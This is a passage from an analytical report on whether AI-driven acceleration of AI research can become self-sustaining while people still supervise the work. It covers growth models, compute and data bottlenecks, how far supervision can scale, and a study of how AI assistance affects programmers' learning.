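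METR's interviews provide some evidence that people are still important to AI research. Staff told METR that research at Anthropic advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions. McCandlish summarises METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic has therefore roughly doubled its pace while people remained involved in the most important work. This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim about human supervision, unless each hour of supervision now covers far more work than it did. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part.

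## Would AI progress speed itself up while people remain in the loop?

If better AI models help to build better ones, part of Anthropic's speed-up could reinforce itself. The acceleration would be self-sustaining if AI progress kept speeding up even with no growth in the number of human researchers or computing power. In recent growth models, this can happen while people still do some of the research, provided that AI keeps taking over enough of the rest. The data are too weak to show whether it will.

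### The Jones law of idea production

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles I. Jones published in 1995. In the form that Tadepalli uses, technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology. For AI, this is often algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the computing power. R is the amount of research, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the research doubles the improvement, but if λ is 0.5, doubling the research multiplies the improvement by only 1.41. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δR^λ × A^(−β). If β is 1 and the amount of research stays constant, the growth rate halves each time technology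 doubles.

Technology can still grow steadily if research effort grows too. Each doubling of research effort then brings λ/β doublings of technology, a ratio economists call the return to research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep growing at a stable rate.

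AI makes the amount of research, R, depend on the level of technology, A. Suppose a 1% improvement in technology leads to m% more research from the same people and computers. The growth rate of technology then rises over time if m × λ/β is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

Full automation therefore does not guarantee acceleration. If AI did all the research, and the amount of research rose in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, m would be 1. Growth would still slow if the return to research were below 1. This possibility is missing from Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

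Some models also allow acceleration without full automation. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whose 2019 model underlies much of this work, emphasised full automation because of the Baumol effect. When machines speed up some essential tasks but not others, the slow tasks account for a growing share of total cost and eventually limit overall progress. Tadepalli adapts their model to AI research and lets the share of slow tasks keep shrinking without ever reaching zero, so progress may speed up even though people always have some work left to do.

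### What if AI did all the research?

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson start by assuming that AI research is fully automated. They imagine a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can run two such researchers. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

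| Doubling | Papers, if each takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers, if each takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the one before, it takes 50% longer. If each requires only 1.5 times as many, it takes 25% less time, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, so some physical limit would have to stop the acceleration. Doublings get faster only if the return to research is above 1. The return is 0.63 in the first case and 1.71 in the second.

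Forethought cites Epoch AI estimates of the return both above and below 1, including 1.4 for computer vision (likely range 0.8 to 2.4) and 0.8 for computer chess. Progress could be rapid even with a return below 1. If software were doubling every month when full automation arrived, it would still improve about 30-fold in just under a year with a return of 0.7.

The model assumes that nobody checks the papers. If people needed two weeks to approve each doubling before the next could begin, the time per doubling in the faster case would shrink towards two weeks instead of zero. Progress would stop speeding up, as the strong claim about human supervision predicts, but software would by then be doubling every two weeks, which is still worryingly fast.

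### A feedback loop that includes people

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that doesn't require AI to do everything. In their model, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises AI capability by y%. Each 1% of extra capability raises research effort by x%, where research effort combines the work of people, the work of AI systems and experimental compute. By the Jones law, xy% more research effort brings λxy% more improvement. The higher level of technology also has its own effect on the rate of improvement, of (1 − β)%. Growth speeds up if the rate of improvement rises by more than 1% in total, so that λxy + (1 − β) > 1. Rearranging gives

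(λ/β) × x × y > 1

The three factors are the return to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to better algorithms.

The paper assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which puts the return to research at about 1. It bases y on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a model's score rises by about 6.5 points when its training compute rises 2.7-fold, and it assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. It counts each extra point as a 100% increase in capability, continuously compounded, so y is about 6.5. The condition then requires x to be above 1/6.5, which means each point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

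Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If the return to research is 1, those 4.5 points have to at least double research effort, or the next doubling of efficiency will take longer.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported getting about four times as much done with Mythos Preview. If research productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, it rose by about 9% per point, also continuously compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken nearly a 12-fold rise over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not self-sustaining at present, especially since they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

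Later evidence supports the same conclusion. METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI had made the company's overall progress about 1.8 times as fast. Spread over 16 points, that speedup would be less than 4% per point. Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain in October, but that was for their own output, with a newer model.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Suppose AI had made researchers only 1.2 times as productive after the first 8 points. The last 8 points would then have raised that to 4 times, a rise of 15% per point, which is almost exactly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has probably been growing, and call for AI companies to keep measuring it.

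The conclusion also depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. One of the listed estimates is tenfold a year for all training methods combined. If research inputs still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point. The 9% would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Two plausible estimates of algorithmic progress therefore give opposite answers, even under the same assumption about how productive the researchers are.

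### Where human work can weaken the loop

Human labour mostly affects x, the response of research effort to AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory spends its money efficiently, x equals the share of its research budget spent on inference compute, multiplied by a factor for how much the value of that compute rises as models improve. They put this factor at 0.15 to 0.3. For x to reach 15%, inference would have to take up about half of the research budget if the factor is 0.3, and all of it if the factor is 0.15.

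No laboratory publishes the share of its budget that goes to AI work, although that share may be growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. But if people are hard to replace, AI work that is cheap and abundant will not keep taking a larger share of the budget, because salaries for the remaining human work will take up more of it.

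In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the Jones law) finds the same effect for research machines in general. A small improvement in machines speeds up progress in proportion to their share of research spending. This share falls as machines get better at the tasks they already do and rises as they take over new ones.

Jones considers a case where machines account for a third of research spending and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Making machines infinitely good at their existing tasks would raise the rate of progress only 2.25-fold. If infinitely good machines also took over a quarter of the tasks that people do, the rate would rise 4-fold, and if they took over 90% of those tasks, 225-fold. He supports the value of 0.5 with estimates from hundreds of scientific and technical fields, but those estimates measured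 how well team members substitute for one another, not how well machines substitute for people.

People may also matter more for some kinds of improvement than for others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, such as in making models cheaper to run, and less with new model designs. Suppose that two necessary processes each account for half of the computation a model uses. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient while people make no progress on the other, overall efficiency only about doubles. Such improvements could produce a growth spurt that looks self-sustaining until there is little room left to improve the easier process.

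Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explicitly accounts for gains lost between one AI system and the next. A better model makes more research possible, but some of that research fails evaluation, waits for scarce experiments or gets stuck in human review. In his model, progress amplifies itself if the gain that gets through outweighs the rate at which research becomes harder. If the potential gain were 1.5 times what amplification requires, amplification would stop once less than two-thirds of that gain got through.

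Slow human review that eventually lets good work through could greatly limit how fast progress amplifies itself, but it doesn't determine whether that amplification happens. In the same example, if a gain took six months to produce a better research system, the extra progress it caused could double only about every ten months, however many agents the laboratory ran. Halving the delay would let that progress double about every five months.

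One laboratory's review process also may not determine whether AI progress speeds itself up, because laboratories learn from one another. Burtsev shows that an industry can amplify its own progress even if no laboratory does so alone. Suppose each of two laboratories gets 0.7 of the feedback needed for amplification from its own work and 0.4 from its rival's. The total is 1.1, which is above the required 1.

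### Low-hanging fruit

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. The robot picks all the apples up to a certain height, including some that people had missed, but can't reach the rest. A second robot with the same reach adds little, whereas a second person could work on the higher branches.

A forum version, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, estimates very loosely that the agents of March 2026 could improve an algorithm by as much as a month of professional work would. Iyer, in *Does AI speed up research?*, quotes a version that puts the figure at about one week. After that, the agents need a stronger model or better tools to make further progress.

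On this account, each new generation of models brings a one-time jump in progress. If a laboratory released three generations a year and each added a month's worth of progress, a year would bring 15 months' worth instead of 12, a gain of 25%. If each added only a week's worth, the gain would be about 6%. In either case, the pace would keep increasing only if each generation added much more than the last or arrived sooner.

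Some experimental evidence supports this. METR tested how well agents could speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people had already made many improvements. Human contributors' work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. According to Cunningham and colleagues, agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Agents should do best on code that only people have optimised, so this kind of test may exaggerate how much they can add to code that other agents have already worked on.

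The model does not specify how often new easy improvements appear. A new idea from a person, such as a different model design, might give agents hundreds of small improvements to find. AI would then multiply the value of human ideas, but progress would still depend on how often people had them. That would fit the weak claim about supervision rather well.

### Two conditions for acceleration

The apple-picking model assumes that there are plenty of robots. Tadepalli models both how many research tasks AI can do and how much AI labour a fixed stock of computers can supply. Suppose that L people do research, AI can do a share α of the tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Even with unlimited AI labour, research capacity can't exceed

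L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

The table gives this ceiling as a multiple of what the L people could do alone.

| σ | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 22 |
| 0.61 | 5.9 | about 370 |

At a σ of 0, the formula is Amdahl's law. At higher values, the ceiling rises much faster as AI takes over more tasks.

A laboratory may be far below the ceiling. With an α of 0.9 and a σ of 0.61, ten AI researchers per human researcher would raise research capacity only about 11-fold, because the amount of AI labour would limit capacity more than the human tasks would. A hundred per human would raise it about 68-fold.

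Sustained acceleration therefore needs both more AI labour and a higher ceiling. Let η be the percentage by which a 1% improvement in technology raises the AI labour that a given amount of inference compute can supply. Let μ be the percentage by which it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The two conditions are

λη > β (efficiency)

λμ > (1 − σ)β (capability)

If only the efficiency condition holds, AI labour becomes abundant, but progress eventually depends on people who can't keep up. If only the capability condition holds, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same amount of AI labour is spread across more tasks.

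Each condition holds exactly when its return is above 1. The return is the number of times that AI labour (for efficiency) or the human ceiling (for capability) doubles when research effort doubles. Tadepalli's baseline estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, so both conditions hold, though the efficiency condition only just holds.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an acceleration, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence, most of which is noisy and historical. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations, so in this model a shortage of AI labour is a more likely obstacle than the work that only people can do.

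The efficiency estimate is uncertain. Tadepalli combines four measures of how fast AI is becoming more efficient, ranging from about 9% to 117% a year, continuously compounded. Using only the lowest would reduce the efficiency return to about 0.1, and using only the highest would raise it to about 1.4.

### How secure is the human condition?

The capability condition is the one that human labour could prevent from holding. A return of 3.45 looks comfortable, but it depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured for AI research. Tadepalli takes the value of 0.61 from Epoch AI's model of the wider economy. He calculates the return as

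capability return = (k × s × g_h) / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

The time horizon's growth rate, g_h, is 1.93 a year, so the horizon doubles every 131 days. The share of that growth due to better software, s, is 0.46, and the growth rate of research staff, g_R, is 0.86. The last input, k, describes how common long tasks are. Each time the horizon doubles, AI takes over a fraction 1 − 2^(−k) of the work that previously only people could do. At the baseline k of 1.31, this is about 60%.

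Demirer and colleagues estimated a σ of 0.25 from users of autocomplete, which lowers the capability return from 3.45 to about 1.8. A σ of 0 would mean that AI work on one task can't make up at all for a lack of human work on another. Even then, the return is about 1.35, so the condition still holds if the other inputs are right.

The value of k is the weakest of them. Tadepalli estimated it from 15 tasks that took skilled people more than four hours. When he included shorter tasks, k fell sharply. The table shows how this affects the capability return.

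| Tasks used to estimate k | k | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tasks above four hours | 1.31 | 3.45 | 1.79 | 1.35 |
| 19 tasks above two hours | 0.73 | 1.92 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 27 tasks above one hour | 0.52 | 1.37 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

At a σ of 0.25, the condition fails if k is below about 0.73, well inside the range of 0.52 to 1.87 that Tadepalli considers plausible. He has reason to prefer the longer tasks, because the formula describes how work becomes scarcer among them. But none of the measured tasks took longer than 18.5 hours, and much of a laboratory's work takes weeks. If projects that take weeks are more common than the 15 tasks suggest, the estimate of k is too high.

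A slower rise in time horizons would have a similar effect. METR's longer series, from 2019 to 2025, has a doubling time of 196 days, and using it would lower the return to 1.2 at a σ of 0.25 and 0.9 at a σ of 0. Naam's reading of OpenAI's data casts more doubt on whether the condition holds, because if the length of real research tasks that agents complete without help has barely changed, the capability return would be close to zero.

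The model can also be compared with what has happened at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about twelve hours early in 2026. Tasks longer than that account for only about 18% of the working time in the tasks Tadepalli used, so AI should already have been able to do about 82% of the work. Claude led just 26% of the work in August, according to Anthropic's index. One reason for the gap is that a task can hardly count as automated if an agent fails at it half the time.

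Tadepalli could reply that only the rate of automation affects his result. If real research tasks were all ten times as long as METR's, AI would do less of the work today, but the share left to people could still shrink just as fast. However, Anthropic's index suggests a much slower rate. Between February and August, the share of work that Claude did not lead fell from over 99% to 74%, a rate of about 0.6 a year, compared with 2.5 a year in Tadepalli's baseline. At that rate, the capability return would be about 0.8, even with a σ of 0.61. Six months of data from a prototype index are a poor basis for a forecast, and automation may speed up after a slow start. But this is one of the few available measures from inside a laboratory, and it doesn't support a return of 3.45.

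Tadepalli's model may also be too pessimistic about AI. If an AI system became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as an efficiency gain on that one task. The model doesn't cover what happens if AI takes over the last human tasks.

### What if people always have to check the work?

In Tadepalli's model, the share of research that only people can do keeps shrinking towards zero. Supervision might not shrink that far. A simple extension, not in his paper, assumes that checking always takes up 5% of research work and that only people can do it. However good AI became at the other 95%, research capacity could never exceed 20 times L at a σ of 0, about 54 times L at 0.25, or about 2,200 times L at 0.61.

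A low value of σ seems more realistic for checking than for most other work. A laboratory that runs a hundred times as many experiments still has to decide which results to believe, and the extra experiments may not help much. But the 5% does not have to stay fixed. Laboratories could check less, as the company that doubled its pull requests did, or find tests that cover more work per hour of human attention.

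With a permanent human share, self-sustaining acceleration is impossible. Once research capacity reaches its ceiling, growth again follows the Jones law and slows as ideas get harder to find. But there could be a lot of progress before then. If the return to research is 1 and staff and computing power stay constant, a 20-fold ceiling would let progress stay above its starting pace until algorithmic efficiency had risen at most 20-fold. That is nearly three years' worth of progress at the recent rate of about threefold a year. A 2,200-fold ceiling would allow about seven years' worth.

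These gains could also arrive quickly. If λ and β are both 1, a laboratory that worked at its ceiling from the start would make either gain in less than a year. A real laboratory would take longer because it would first have to automate the other 95% of the work and find enough computing power to do it.

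## Is human labour the scarcest input, or are computing power and data scarcer?

In AI research, computing power for experiments or data for training may be scarcer than human labour. A shortage of either could hold back progress even while supervisors had time to spare. The bottleneck is the input that would raise progress most if a laboratory had a little more of it and the same amount of everything else.

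In principle, a laboratory's budget shows which input is scarcest, because an efficient laboratory's share of spending on each input reflects how strongly research effort responds to it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries. By this measure, 10% more researchers would have raised research effort by about 3%, and 10% more of everything else, presumably mostly computing, by about 7%. But the measure assumes that laboratories can buy as much of each input as they want at the going price. If they can't get enough capable supervisors or chips, an extra one is worth more than its price, and the budget share understates the shortage.

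### What laboratories bought as prices changed

A shortage of one input matters less if another can replace it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily researchers and experimental compute can replace each other. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

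The method infers the elasticity of substitution from how much more compute per researcher the laboratories used as pay rose relative to the price of computing. The baseline estimate is 2.58, meaning that a laboratory uses about 28% more compute per researcher when pay rises 10% relative to the price of computing. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories increased their compute per employee more than proportionally. This suggests that plentiful research labour could make up for scarce compute.

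A second version counts experiments close in size to the largest models instead of raw compute. A realistic test of a new idea takes more compute as those models grow, so the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages even though chips got cheaper. The laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that researchers could not replace experiments. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

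The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different figure for OpenAI in the same year, when 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the elasticity, but estimates for a single company and year differ so much that it is hard to be confident the ratio held steady for a decade.

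The baseline estimate also drops to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. An elasticity below 1 limits what labour alone can achieve, but at 0.89, with equal weights on the two inputs, that limit would be about 300 times the starting level.

Later work treats the question as open. Tadepalli describes the estimates as ranging from perfect complements to substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, say it is not obvious how people, AI systems and experiments combine, partly because nobody understands well how much extra intelligence helps. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions behind the debate are weaker than most people realise.

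### What if research labour were 900 times as plentiful?

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional machines. The scenario removes the shortage of human labour, including supervision.

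Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already held up by a lack of available machines. The table shows their estimates for the overall pace of progress.

| Researcher | Progress that normally takes | Would take | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 |
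| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 |

Forethought summarises these estimates as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times. In the constant elasticity formula with equal weights, multiplying labour by 900 doubles output if the elasticity is 0.5 and raises it 20-fold if the elasticity is about 0.93. Even the most optimistic researcher therefore expected something other than labour to keep the speed-up far below 900 times.

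Researchers disagreed widely about how much better use AI researchers could make of the same machines. Estimates of the gain from removing every bug ranged from 5% to 5-fold. Small experiments would benefit most, because they are limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code. But some techniques only work on large models. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 but may not improve GPT-2.

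Five people are too few to support a numerical estimate. Forethought found them through its own professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. They were also guessing about a situation nobody has experienced, and they did so well before the current generation of agents. Researcher 4 expected the speed-up to shrink over longer periods, while researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow.

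### Could AI researchers work around a shortage of compute?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls compute one of the strongest objections to rapid acceleration, but does not find it convincing. Economists' estimates of how well labour replaces capital in other industries (the elasticity of substitution) imply that AI software progress could reach at most 2 to 100 times its current pace, however many AI researchers there were. Forethought considers a limit below 10 times implausible, because it would apply even to trillions of superintelligent researchers. Its best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, which puts the limit at about 32 times the current pace or higher.

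The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and where firms added more workers rather than smarter or faster ones. This weakens the case for a low limit but isn't evidence for a high one. Forethought expects AI researchers to concentrate on whichever kind of research needs the least compute, such as better tools for existing models. At an elasticity of 0.83, 900 times the labour would raise the pace about 10-fold. Most of the interviewees gave lower estimates, but they had imagined AI researchers who were no more able than existing staff.

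Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same machines can run more of them. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are near the size of the largest models, so they grow as fast as the models do. Forethought replies that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a good argument against the near-zero elasticity in Whitfill and Wu's second version.

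Progress in algorithms may have depended on the growth of training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes innovations that depend on scale, so software may be hard to improve quickly without more training compute. Epoch AI calls the evidence shaky and thinks AI researchers might find ways around the problem. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the debate depends partly on whether the key improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

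Forethought has since conceded part of this point. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), it considers the case where algorithmic progress would run at half its speed if training compute stopped growing. The return to research would then also halve. A return of 1.4, for example, would fall to 0.7, and progress would slow down instead of speeding up. Forethought says this could very plausibly block an acceleration driven by software alone. In 2025 it had estimated a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute would grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

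### Can AI systems make the data they need?

Forethought expects data shortages to slow an acceleration in AI development but not prevent it. Forethought is least concerned about the quantity of data, because better algorithms need less data to reach the same capability and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

Data quality is a bigger problem. Developers now pay experts to demonstrate difficult work, and build training tasks from software that people have written. Once AI systems surpass the best people, they will have to construct better examples themselves. They will also lack data on their own inventions. Today's models were trained on millions of human-written posts, tutorials and programs about the Transformer, the standard design for language models. At first, only a handful of AI-written papers would describe a new design. An AI system could therefore match human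 researchers on existing methods but do worse than them on methods it invents.

Forethought argues that these handicaps make every step harder by roughly the same proportion. Suppose successive generations of AI would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months to develop without them. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so the steps still get shorter. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time. The argument depends on the proportion staying constant, which nobody has measured. If the multiplier instead grew by a third with each generation, from 1.5 to 2 to about 2.7, every generation in this example would take 18 months and there would be no acceleration.

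All of this applies after AI has caught up with human researchers. Forethought accepts that, before then, a shortage of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of code to learn from but there are few examples of good research judgement.

At this stage, a shortage of data can result from a shortage of skilled people. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company builds simulated tasks on which models practise. He says that a lack of human expertise severely limits this work. To train models to resist malicious instructions, for example, his company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and the supply of good ones is limited. He warns that developers who hurry will "just produce slop". A laboratory may also want these experts to supervise its agents, and the time they spend on training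 data would leave them less for supervision.

### How much must AI learn from the real world?

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, told Transformer that much of the necessary data does not exist yet, because it is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. He imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He suspects that AI developers would need months of recordings just to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that many such delays would together add several years to an AI takeoff.

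Cotra and Narayanan debated the same problem in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* in April 2025. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that AI systems often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations. This takes time, and people may be reluctant to tolerate the mistakes. Transformer cites a case study of self-driving cars by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The game-playing system AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken decades because safety limits how quickly each round of learning can happen.

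Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, thought that training on games, code and a company's internal work might carry over to other tasks, so that AI would need little real-world data. Narayanan agreed that this would count against his view. He said he would find it very convincing if a small team built an agent that could shop reliably, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. Evidence that AI companies were deferring to their systems across broad areas, up to the level of team leads, would also substantially change his views. Anthropic's figures from August 2026 are partial evidence of this, but people were still correcting and approving work that Claude led.

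Narayanan's speed limit, the slow pace of real-world learning, applies less to AI research than to most other work. A laboratory that wants AI to learn research already does research itself and can study every failure. The limit would delay AI more in driving or medicine.

### When more agents don't help

Even with plenty of labour, compute and data, progress could stall if nobody could divide the work among all the agents and combine the results. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that the usual growth models overlook this. The models allow for duplicated work, but they assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, without end. Trammell proposes that there is a limit to how much research effort can be useful at any given time.

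Part of the ceiling comes from steps that have to happen in order, and part comes from coordination, since agents have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. One of Forethought's interviewees also worried that AI researchers might create work for each other by having to review each other's code.

Better tools can raise the ceiling. If they improve at least as fast as research effort grows, Trammell's model gives the same result as the usual models. If they improve more slowly than research effort grows, but still faster than the technology, progress still explodes, but later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

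A shortage of supervisors is a different problem. Suppose a project needs 20 experiments, each of which takes three days and depends on the one before. If a supervisor also takes a day to approve each result, the project lasts 80 days. More supervisors could save at most 20 of those days, and even with more agents, the total could not fall below 60. Faster chips could shorten it further, and so could a method that let some experiments run in parallel. The two problems are harder to separate when supervisors coordinate the work, as they often do now.

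Trammell expects AI agents doing research to be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because new agents can start with the same knowledge and share complete records of their work. No one knows how much this would raise the limit on what adding more researchers can achieve. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of a small model, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time.

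### How the bottleneck moves

If research labour and compute are poor substitutes, making one plentiful turns the other into the bottleneck. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5 and, at first, 1% more of either raises output by 0.5%. If AI then makes labour ten times as plentiful, 1% more labour raises output by only 0.09%, while 1% more compute raises it by 0.91%. If compute later grows 100-fold, the two figures swap and labour becomes the bottleneck.

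Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, faster than laboratories have been adding staff. Without help from AI, people would therefore become scarcer relative to computing power. AI agents counteract this by adding labour, but they also run on chips, so a laboratory that runs more of them has less compute left for experiments unless it buys more. Tadepalli's efficiency condition concerns how much AI labour those chips can supply.

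The scarcest input can change quickly. Once a laboratory buys enough machines to clear a queue of experiments, its researchers may face more results than they can judge. The interviewees emphasised compute, but they were describing a company that no longer needed supervisors, so their view is compatible with a shortage of supervisors today.

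## Can supervision be expanded with more people or with AI reviewers?

Staff numbers at the leading AI laboratories grew about two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025. Tadepalli's baseline growth rate for research staff, 0.86 a year, is equivalent to 2.4-fold annual growth. A laboratory short of supervisors could therefore try to hire more, or hand some of the reviewing to AI systems. Both would expand supervision, but less than in proportion to the number of staff or agents added.

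### How many of a laboratory's staff can supervise?

Most people at a laboratory that grows this fast are new. If its staff grows 2.4-fold a year and nobody leaves, 58% have joined within the past year, and only 17% have been there for more than two years.

Newcomers also need supervision. Suppose a new researcher takes a year to become a useful supervisor, and until then takes up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time. A laboratory of 1,000 people would have 417 experienced staff, and training would take the equivalent of 117 of them working full time. That would leave the equivalent of 300 full-time supervisors, less than a third of the headcount. If newcomers took three years to become useful supervisors, the laboratory would have only about 70 experienced staff, too few to train everyone else.

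Steady hiring would still raise the supply of supervision 2.4-fold a year, as fast as headcount, though the supply is smaller than headcount suggests. A sudden burst of hiring does more harm because, as Brooks observed of late software projects, training newcomers takes up experienced people's time. If 400 experienced people took on 2,000 newcomers at once, training would take all of the experienced people's time. If the laboratory of 1,000 stopped hiring instead, its supply of supervision would more than triple within a year, as the newcomers learned the work and no longer needed help.

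Many recruits already have experience. An engineer who moves from one leading laboratory to another may be useful within weeks, but the industry gains nobody. Growth at this rate also can't last long, because a laboratory of 2,000 people would have nearly 160,000 after five years and would run out of experienced recruits well before then.

### Do people learn less when AI does the work?

Supervisors have mostly learned by doing the work that AI is now taking over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants, where operators watch automatic controls and take over when the controls fail. Skills fade without use, so an operator who mostly watches will be out of practice when something goes wrong, which is when the job needs the most skill. Bainbridge pointed out that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who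 had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

AI laboratories are in a similar position, since their senior researchers learned to write and debug training code before agents could do it for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers who use AI learn less. Their experiment, part of an Anthropic research programme, involved 52 people who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could produce complete, correct solutions. All 52 then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading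 code and debugging, skills that a supervisor of AI-written code would need.

Anthropic reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on the debugging questions. The median person without AI ran into three errors during the task, compared with one for the median person with AI. Shen and Tamkin think people learned the library by fixing those errors.

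Scores varied a good deal with how people used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
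| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

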